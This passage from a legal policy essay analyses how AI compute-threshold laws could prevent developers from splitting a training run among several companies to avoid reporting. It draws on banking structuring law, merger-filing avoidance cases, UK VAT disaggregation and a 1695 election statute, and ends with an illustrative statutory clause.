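A legislature could prohibit dividing a training run to stay below the threshold, rather than try to work out who is in charge. This would be a purpose test, like the part of section VI that voided deeds made to multiply votes. A, B and C would break the law if they split their run to avoid reporting it, but not if they split it because none of them could afford the whole run, even though the model would be the same.

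Under an aggregation rule, an official adds separate amounts together and compares the total with the threshold, regardless of why anyone kept them apart. American banking law has both an aggregation rule and a purpose test.

### Cash deposits over $10,000

According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which is considering a higher threshold. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash received or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. This aggregation rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) and remains in the current code.

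In 1986, Congress made it an offence to break up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" a reporting requirement (U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). Drug traffickers had been converting their cash in small amounts, and several appeals courts did not consider this a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

A Senate report on the 1986 law used the example of a person with $18,000 in cash. The table shows how both rules apply to that sum.

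| What the customer does | Does the bank have to report it? | Has she committed the offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon at one bank | Yes, if the bank knows that both deposits are hers | Only if she was trying to prevent a report |
| Deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to prevent a report | No | Yes |
| Deposits $9,000 at each of two banks on Monday to prevent a report | No, because neither bank knows about the other deposit | Yes |
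| Deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday because her shop took that much each day | No | No |

The bank's records for Monday and Tuesday look the same whether she is hiding money or running a busy shop, so a prosecutor needs evidence of what she was trying to do to convict her.

Banks also have to decide when to add up deposits by companies with the same owner. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, advises them in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) to presume that separate companies are independent. But a bank can treat them as one if, for example, they share staff and an address, or one repeatedly pays another's bills. If two such companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000 without needing to know why the owner formed two companies.

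A cloud provider could treat A, B and C the same way. If they shared engineers and a bank account and were training one model, the provider would add their shares and report 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Three universities with separate staff and budgets would normally be counted separately, even if they shared a model.

### What Waldemar Ratzlaf knew

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of the debt. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but not a payment by cashier's cheque from a bank. It provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

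Ratzlaf and his wife bought cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks they asked for two, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled the purchase. Ratzlaf went back to the casino and paid $76,000, the value of eight cheques. The cancelled purchases are good evidence that he meant to avoid the reports, because he was willing to buy the cheques until he heard about the reporting.

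Ratzlaf admitted he had split the payments to avoid the reports, but argued that he had not known this was illegal. At the time, the penalty clause covered only people who broke the law "willfully". The Court held, by five votes to four, that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was a crime.

Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring was "not inevitably nefarious". She gave the examples of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce her risk of a tax audit, and of people who fear that a bank's report would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun dissented. He thought that anyone who deliberately evades a bank's reporting duty already knows that the law regulates large cash payments, and that this was enough warning.

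According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators had generally not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked the courts to reopen theirs. Congress changed the law in September 1994, eight months after the decision, by giving the offence its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now must prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but not that he knew structuring was a crime. A convicted defendant can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

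The drafters of a compute law would have to make the same choice. A developer spending $147 million on a training run could claim ignorance of the law less plausibly than a gambler could. But if prosecutors had to prove that the founder knew splitting was illegal, he would have a reason not to ask his lawyers whether it was.

### Merger filings and a $900 sale

A purpose test can also cancel a split's effect, as section VI did. American merger law has such a test. Companies planning large deals must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice and wait for a review. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), officials disregard any device used to avoid this duty and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

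In one example in the regulation, a buyer wants twenty hardware stores, each a separate company with the same owner. The parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and transfer four stores a day for five days. Each contract is below the filing threshold of $50 million, which officials adjust over time. But the whole sale is worth $60 million, so the parties must file as if they had signed one contract.

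The FTC brought a case against Canon and Toshiba. Toshiba needed money quickly to avoid bankruptcy and wanted to sell its medical subsidiary to Canon. According to the FTC, they arranged for a new company, MS Holding, to buy all the subsidiary's voting shares for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to acquire the rest. Neither purchase by itself required a filing.

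MS Holding would later hand the subsidiary over to Canon for a fixed fee, however well the business did. It was a nominee, much like the temporary voters that English landowners used. The FTC alleged that Toshiba had in substance sold the subsidiary to Canon at the start, before any filing. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle. The penalties totalled less than 0.1 per cent of the price, so they may not deter a company that badly needs to close a deal.

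Under the merger rule, an investor can deliberately buy fewer shares to escape a review, because the purchase really is small. By the same reasoning, a developer could limit a model to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid having to report it. The founder of A, B and C could not claim to be below the threshold, because his model takes 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP however he divides the work.

### Evidence about A, B and C

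A regulator would have to prove that A, B and C trained one model and that somebody divided the work to avoid having to report it. Some of the most obvious evidence proves only that the companies are connected. If one investor funded all three, he probably knew about the whole model, but he may have had ordinary business reasons for using three companies. Shared engineers are also mainly evidence that the companies are connected, just as shared staff are evidence of a connection between banks.

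Timing is more revealing. If the founder registered B and C soon after his engineers calculated that the model would exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a likely reason for the split. An earlier plan for A to do all the training would be even stronger evidence, because it would show what he wanted before he thought about the law. If the three companies had been training their own models for years, the split would look less suspicious.

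The regulator should also find out what happened to the weights. In an informal interpretation, the FTC mentions two signs of an avoidance device: the new owner never really gets the benefits of ownership, or the parties undo the transfer soon afterwards. If B and C delete their copies and return the finished weights to A for a fixed fee, they resemble MS Holding. If each company keeps a copy and builds its own products with it, the partnership is more likely to be real.

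The size of each share might also help show why a split was made. Ratzlaf's cheques were only $500 below the limit. Three companies that each stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would similarly have to explain why they all stopped just below the threshold. But the founder of A, B and C could point out that two companies would have been enough to avoid the law, so avoidance does not explain the third.

Unnecessary expense would count against a founder. If he already had a suitable building but accepted the large extra cost of training over the internet, he must have expected something in return.

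### When the split also had a real reason

The founder might reply that no site had enough electricity. At about 11,700 H100 chips for each third, a 100-day run would need about 35,100 in all. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run needs

35,100 × 1.4 ≈ 49,000 kilowatts,

or 49 megawatts. Each third needs about 16. If no available site can supply more than 20 megawatts, the founder has a good reason to use three buildings.

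But the founder doesn't need three companies. Company A could rent all three sites and report the total compute. It could also train at one site for 300 days, though he might reasonably object to the delay.

FTC staff deal with mixed motives by asking where the benefit of a structure comes from. Toshiba had a respectable reason to want its money early, but it could get it early only by delaying the filing. If a company chose a structure to save tax, and that structure also made a filing unnecessary, staff would not object, because the tax saving has nothing to do with the filing. Under this approach, the founder could use three sites, because they bring him more electricity, but he could not use three companies if their only benefit to him is avoiding the report.

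The case is harder if the founder's bank insists on lending to a separate company for each site, so that a failure at one doesn't endanger the other loans. He would then have formed A, B and C even without a threshold, although he may have been glad to avoid the report. If the law covered only splits made solely to avoid the threshold, it would not apply to him, and almost anyone with a competent lawyer could escape it too. If any wish to avoid the report were enough, he could be found to have broken the law because of one email noting the advantage, even though he would have chosen the same arrangement anyway.

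A compromise would be to ask whether the founder would have divided the run in the same way without the threshold. This seems fairer, but it requires officials to judge a hypothetical situation. If he proves that the bank required three companies, nobody has to report a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the public knows as little about it as if he had set out to evade the law.

The participants may also have different purposes. The founder may want to avoid the report, while B's managers just want a paying customer. The banking offence covers people who assist in structuring, but only if they too act for the purpose of evading the report. A compute law could penalise the founder and spare managers who did not know his plan.

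### Proving motive without punishing honest planning

Officials rarely enforce purpose tests, and critics can cite this against them. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of federal prosecution data from July 2026, listed four convictions for the banking offence in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The case against Canon and Toshiba was the first in several years in which the authorities sought penalties under the merger rule. The small number of cases is weak evidence that motive is too hard to prove, because the rules may deter people and prosecutors may prefer to charge more serious crimes.

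Purpose tests may also discourage honest planning. In *Ratzlaf*, the Court recalled saying in 1873 that a debtor could legally write two cheques for $10 instead of one for $20 to avoid a two-cent stamp duty. Many taxpayers also gave a relative $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day, because the tax exemption renewed each year. Three universities might reasonably ask why sharing a training run should be more suspicious. Their lawyers could advise them to abandon the project in case an official misread a memo about the threshold.

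A presumption would make motive easier to prove. If companies with the same owner passed weights to one another and their combined compute exceeded the threshold, the law could presume that they had split the run to avoid a report. The owner could give another reason, and he would have the records to support it. This seems fair if losing means filing a late report, but it would be harder to defend if he could go to prison for failing to explain himself. The presumption would not apply to the three universities, because they have no common owner.

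Developers could also ask for a ruling before they start, though they would want a more definite one than FinCEN gave in *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*. A bank had asked about a man who owned three businesses and paid all their employees from one account, and FinCEN replied that the answer depended on all the facts and circumstances.

Rulings can also change. According to an FTC notice, the agency's staff in 2020 withdrew their 2003 advice that special dividends (one-off payments to shareholders) could never be avoidance devices. A ruling on a training run would have to come before the run began, and it should protect anyone who relied on it until officials withdrew it.

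The FTC's advice has not always been easy to reconcile either. The informal interpretation on undone transfers concerned an investor who wanted to put shares in a trust, partly to disclose less about his other holdings. It accepted the plan on the basis that his reasons did not matter as long as the transfer was real. This resembles the English court's 1846 decision that a genuine sale of land was valid even if the parties hoped to create votes. In the Canon case, by contrast, FTC staff argued that a legitimate reason was not a sufficient defence.

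A milder law would punish only concealment. Companies could divide a run for any reason, as long as they answered truthfully when asked where their weights came from and where they sent them. Honest developers would have little to fear. But without an aggregation rule requiring someone to add the shares together, A, B and C could describe their whole plan and still have no duty to report the model. Ratzlaf might have escaped a law of this kind too, since the Court does not mention any false statement by him.

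Banking law has another approach that doesn't require proof of an individual's motive. The Treasury can order banks in a particular area to keep extra records or report smaller transactions if it has reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to prevent evasion. An AI regulator with a similar power could require cloud providers, for six months, to report training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and then check whether several customers were training the same model. The providers would have more paperwork, but innocent customers would not have to defend their motives.

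### Anti-avoidance clauses in AI law

At least one American rule with thresholds for AI training compute already has an anti-avoidance clause, but the rule regulates investors. Since January 2025, the Treasury has restricted American investment in certain Chinese technology companies (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the banned investments include those in companies developing AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The threshold is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data.

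The clause, *Evasions; attempts; causing violations; conspiracies* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits any action that "evades or avoids" the rule's prohibitions or has the purpose of doing so. If A, B and C were Chinese companies, each would still exceed 10^25 FLOP, but if sixteen companies shared the run, none of them would. An American who arranged a sixteen-way split so that he could invest in the companies would probably violate the clause.

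The wording may be broad enough to cover avoidance without proof of purpose. That reading would be hard to apply, because anyone who invests in a small developer avoids the prohibition on investing in large ones. The clause mentions only prohibitions, but the rule also requires investors to notify the Treasury of some investments that it doesn't ban. The clause may therefore not cover someone who splits an investment to escape notification, the duty most like those in California and New York. The Treasury has to issue new regulations by March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), and could settle the point then.

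The definitions that decide who must report under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act contain no such purpose test. The two state laws do mention intention, but it concerns the amount of compute, not the reason for dividing it. Even if an official proved that the founder had created B and C only to avoid a report, the official would still have to show that somebody met the ordinary definition of a frontier developer.

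The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, is a more suitable model. Article 13 forbids a company to divide its services to get around the Act's numerical thresholds. If the European Commission suspects a company of doing this, it can demand relevant information and can still designate the company as covered. A similar clause would add less to the EU AI Act than to the state laws, because the Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, without proving why anyone divided the training.

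## Where the comparison between votes and compute holds and where it fails

A regulator that can add up the compute in a divided training run without asking why anyone divided it is much like a sheriff faced with two voters for one house. The other rules in section VI also have rough modern counterparts.

| Rule of 1695 | What an official had to find out | Counterpart for a training run | Similar rule in modern law |
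|---|---|---|---|
| Rents rule | Who receives the income from the land | Who profits from the model or directs the run | The US Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions |
| Purpose test | Whether someone made the deed to multiply votes | Whether someone divided the run to avoid a report | Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act |
| One-house rule | Whether two people claim a vote for one house | Whether several companies' operations went into one model | The EU AI Act's cumulative total |

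Formal title has no row, because Parliament wrote section VI to look behind deeds.

The one-house rule is the best match, because it applies to a single thing, however many people own it. The counting differs, because a sheriff turned away the second claimant, while a regulator adds the second company's computing operations to the first's. A model is also easier to recognise as one thing than an estate was. A field cut out of an estate is still a field, so ten parcels could pass for ten tenements. But company B's third of the training consists of changes to company A's weights and is useless without them.

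The rents rule fits compute least well. Income from land qualified a man to vote, so an official who asked who received the rents was checking the qualification itself. The duty to report a model doesn't depend on the money it earns, so profit is only a clue to who controls A, B and C.

### What forty shillings and 10^26 FLOP stand for

In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (reproduced by Project Gutenberg) that the true purpose of the property qualification was to exclude people so poor that others presumed they had "no will of their own". Such voters might sell their votes or obey a master, which would give a rich man more than his share of influence. When Parliament set the threshold at forty shillings a year, he wrote, that income could buy the necessities of life and make a hard-working man independent. Parliament's stated reason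 in 1429 was the fear of riots, so Blackstone may have been justifying an old rule in new terms. But on his account, income was a proxy for independence, much as training compute is a proxy for capability.

Splitting defeats both proxies in the same way. A nominee has forty shillings on paper but still votes as the landowner tells him. Likewise, each of the founder's companies has 5 × 10^25 FLOP on paper, but the model still has the abilities that come from 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

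Both numbers also wear out when nobody is evading anything. Blackstone estimated that a man in his day needed £20 a year to match forty shillings under Henry VI, so the qualification had lost nine-tenths of its real value in a little over three centuries. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, the same tenfold change takes

9 × log₂(10) ≈ 30 months.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, is about legal rules whose proxies stop working. Such a rule can cover cases its purpose does not require (overinclusive) or miss cases its purpose does require (underinclusive). The article predicts that any compute threshold will soon do both. Cheaper chips will put more harmless models above the threshold, as inflation put poorer men above forty shillings. Better algorithms will also let more capable models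 stay below it, an effect that inflation did not have on the forty-shilling rule.

An imperfect proxy can still be the best rule available. In an example LawAI borrows from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, drivers and police can apply a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit far more consistently than an order to drive safely.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Splitting a training run undermines the first condition, and a rule against splitting can repair only that one. Better algorithms can still make models below the threshold dangerous, and so can the compute a model uses to answer its users. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold law attaches a duty to that compute.

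### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

American export law offers a close precedent for using small parts to get around a compute limit. The government restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the limit was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and that officials raised it six times, reaching 85,000 in 2000.

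The limit mattered much less once people learned, in the late 1990s, to link large numbers of ordinary computers, each below the limit, into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still used MTOPS until 2006. Buyers did not even need to split the computers among separate owners, because the rule applied to each machine separately.

Raising the limit kept up with faster machines but could not deal with machines linked together. Similarly, lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would keep up with better algorithms, but the founder of A, B and C could respond by splitting the compute among sixteen companies. To prevent that, the legislature has to change what the law counts.

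Courts might not close a loophole that a statute's wording leaves open. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made manufacturers of digital recorders pay royalties, but its definition of a digital music recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied only from hard drives, a federal appeals court acknowledged that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but still followed the wording. A court might read California's definition of a frontier developer the same way and count only the compute that each company used.

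*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends writing a rule's purpose into its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly. It says there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A purpose clause might still have helped in the 1846 case on paid-for freeholds, since the 1695 Act gives no reason for section VI.

The article's best example of a fast correction comes from the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. NVIDIA altered two of its chips to comply and kept selling them there. A year later the department banned the altered versions too, with less than a week's notice. California chose a slower method. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's coverage by regulation, so any correction has to wait for a recommendation and a new law.

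### Where the parts come back together

Splitting is easy for both landowners and developers because only the paperwork has to change. The same farmers can plough the same fields, and the same chips can run in the same building. But someone has to combine the parts afterward. Ten votes help a landowner only if the clerks count them for the same candidate, and three shares of a training run help a developer only if they end up in one set of weights.

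Poll books and finished model weights both give officials a place to look, but each has a weakness. A poll book named every voter but listed the ten nominees among hundreds of honest supporters of the same candidate. The finished weights contain no unrelated company's work, but they don't show who trained the model or how many operations the training took.

### A minimum for votes and a maximum for compute

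The landowner split land to gain a benefit, so each parcel had to meet a minimum, whereas the developer splits compute to avoid a burden, so each share must not exceed a maximum. The minimum limited the £20 estate to ten votes, and Parliament could lower that limit by raising the minimum, as it did for most life interests in 1832. A maximum sets no such limit, so the developer can use any number of companies from two upwards, subject only to the cost of forming them and coordinating their work.

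A man also had to claim his vote in person. A candidate could demand an oath from him at the poll, and after 1711 he needed a year of rents from the land before he could vote. A company that stays below a compute threshold does not have to approach anyone, so an official who has doubts about it receives no report. Oaths and waiting periods screen people who come forward, so the lesson that they can do much of the enforcement is weaker for compute.

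Mistakes are also less serious with compute than with votes. The one-house rule could deprive an honest man of his vote, whereas wrongly counting two companies together would usually mean only some paperwork for them. A legislature can therefore use a broader counting rule for compute than Parliament could for votes.

British value-added tax is a better model here than the franchise. A business must register for the tax once its taxable sales pass a threshold, so an owner may be tempted to split one business into several to stay below it. Under *Registration in respect of taxable supplies* (2019), a schedule to the Value Added Tax Act 1994, officials judge whether a split is artificial by the "financial, economic and organisational links" between the people involved.

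*VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, a manual from the tax authority HMRC, lists the conditions for treating separate businesses as one. Each person must make, or have made, taxable sales. Those sales must be part of a wider activity that the person carries on, or used to carry on, with others, and the whole activity must be large enough to require VAT registration. HMRC explains that the resulting partnership exists only for VAT, so the businesses remain separate for other purposes. A compute rule that also counted past activity would cover companies that take turns at training.

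The timing would need to change, however, so that a compute rule counts from the first operation. In a case published by BAILII (2006), a husband and wife who ran a hair and beauty salon appealed against directions that officials had issued on 11 July 2005. The directions treated the couple as a single taxable person and registered them from 10 August. A salon goes on trading, so there is still business to regulate when an order takes effect after thirty days. If a regulator discovered the link between A, B and C on day 75 of a 100-day run, the same delay would outlast the training.

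### Public votes and private training

The 1695 Act required the sheriff to take the poll in an open or public place. It also let each candidate name an inspector to watch every clerk (British History Online). Rival candidates had a strong reason to use these rights. Cecill, for example, had lost Hertfordshire by only sixteen votes.

Section VI could therefore do without investigators. When A, B and C avoid a report by splitting their compute, nobody is harmed as directly as a losing candidate. A competitor that files its own reports might resent their advantage, but it can't see into their data centres. This weakens the idea that a legislature can ban splitting in one sentence and leave enforcement to objectors. The 1695 ban did not stop vote-making even with rivals watching every poll, and a similar ban on splitting compute would probably achieve less.

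The European Union's Digital Markets Act lets officials demand information once they suspect a split, but they first need some reason to suspect one. Objectors in county elections could start from the poll book, which clerks compiled whether or not anyone suspected fraud. A regulator of compute would need a similar routine record of who trained each model and whose weights they started from.

### Cancelling a vote and cancelling a training run

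Section VI of the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* cancelled a vote by voiding the deed behind it. A court could also declare A's transfer of weights to B void and order B to delete its copy. But if C has already finished the training, the model will still work just as well. Merger lawyers have a similar problem with undoing completed deals, which they compare to having to "unscramble the eggs" (quoted in HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance*, 2026).

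Cancelling a scheme's paperwork, the most distinctive remedy in the 1695 law, would therefore do little to stop people splitting compute. A law on compute has to attribute the training operations to someone or penalise whoever arranged the split.

Penalties alone can come very late. HSF Kramer describes how the British construction company Beazer took over Koppers, an American chemical company. In 1987 Beazer bought $14.8 million worth of Koppers shares, just below the $15 million threshold for notifying the authorities. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner held half, so that nobody formally controlled it. The partnership bought more shares without a filing, and Beazer later bought out its partners on terms agreed in advance. The authorities sued in August 1992, four years after the takeover, and Beazer agreed to pay $760,000. A partnership like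 this would also defeat a compute rule that applied only when one owner held half the shares.

Attribution works better if it does not depend on purpose. In December 2025 NVIDIA paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, an AI chip maker, and hired many of its key employees. The companies did not file for a merger review, and two senators suggested that they might have arranged the deal to avoid one. HSF Kramer disagrees, partly because Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others. By similar reasoning, if B took a genuine licence to A's weights and trained them further, both companies might pass a purpose test even though their model exceeded the threshold.

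### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It counts compute per model, places the duty on whoever directs the training run, and uses purpose only to decide on a penalty.

> *Illustration: training divided among several persons*
>
> (1) A model's training compute includes every operation that anyone used to produce its weights, whether at the same time or in turn, and whoever owned or rented the machines.
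>
> (2) If the total exceeds 10^26 operations, or will under the developers' plan, the persons who direct the training must ensure that one of them reports the model. A person directs the training if they have the right, alone or jointly, to decide the model's size, the amount of training or who receives the finished weights. Anyone with more than half the votes in two or more of the companies involved counts as directing the training unless they prove otherwise.
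>
> (3) Subsection (2) does not apply to a person who starts from published weights, has no agreement or understanding with those who trained them, and uses no more than 10^26 operations.
>
> (4) Anyone who uses more than 10^24 operations to train a model must tell the regulator who directs the work and with whom they exchange weights or updates.
>
> (5) Anyone who divides training by contractual, technical or other means to avoid a report must pay a penalty. Their purpose does not affect the total in subsection (1).
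>
> (6) Nothing in this section combines the revenue of separate persons or makes one liable for another's debts.

The total for A, B and C is 1.5 × 10^26 operations. If the founder owns all three, the law presumes that he directs the run, and he has to make sure that somebody reports it. If he owns no shares but chose the model's size, subsection (2) still covers him, though the regulator has to prove his role. The regulator can start from the declarations, because B has to name A and C has to name B.

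The founder must report the model whatever his reasons for forming B and C, but he pays a penalty only if he formed them to escape the threshold. He pays nothing if, for example, his bank insisted on a separate borrower for each site.

Subsection (3) protects the graduate student, but it is also the easiest part to abuse. B could still claim to have found A's weights online, though it would have to lie to the regulator about its dealings with A. A long line of unconnected developers, each improving the previous one's published model, would not have to report under this clause.

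Now suppose the three universities share the run. They decide the model's size together, so they choose one member to report all 1.5 × 10^26 operations. They pay no penalty, and subsection (6) keeps their revenues separate. Each must also file the short declaration in subsection (4), which is a small burden for an institution using 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York currently exempts the Empire AI Consortium and accredited universities engaged in academic research, while California has no such exemption. A legislature that wanted to keep the exemption could free universities from reporting but still count their operations toward the model's total. Otherwise a company could do 9 × 10^25 FLOP of the training itself, leave the other 6 × 10^25 to a university partner, and have nothing to report.
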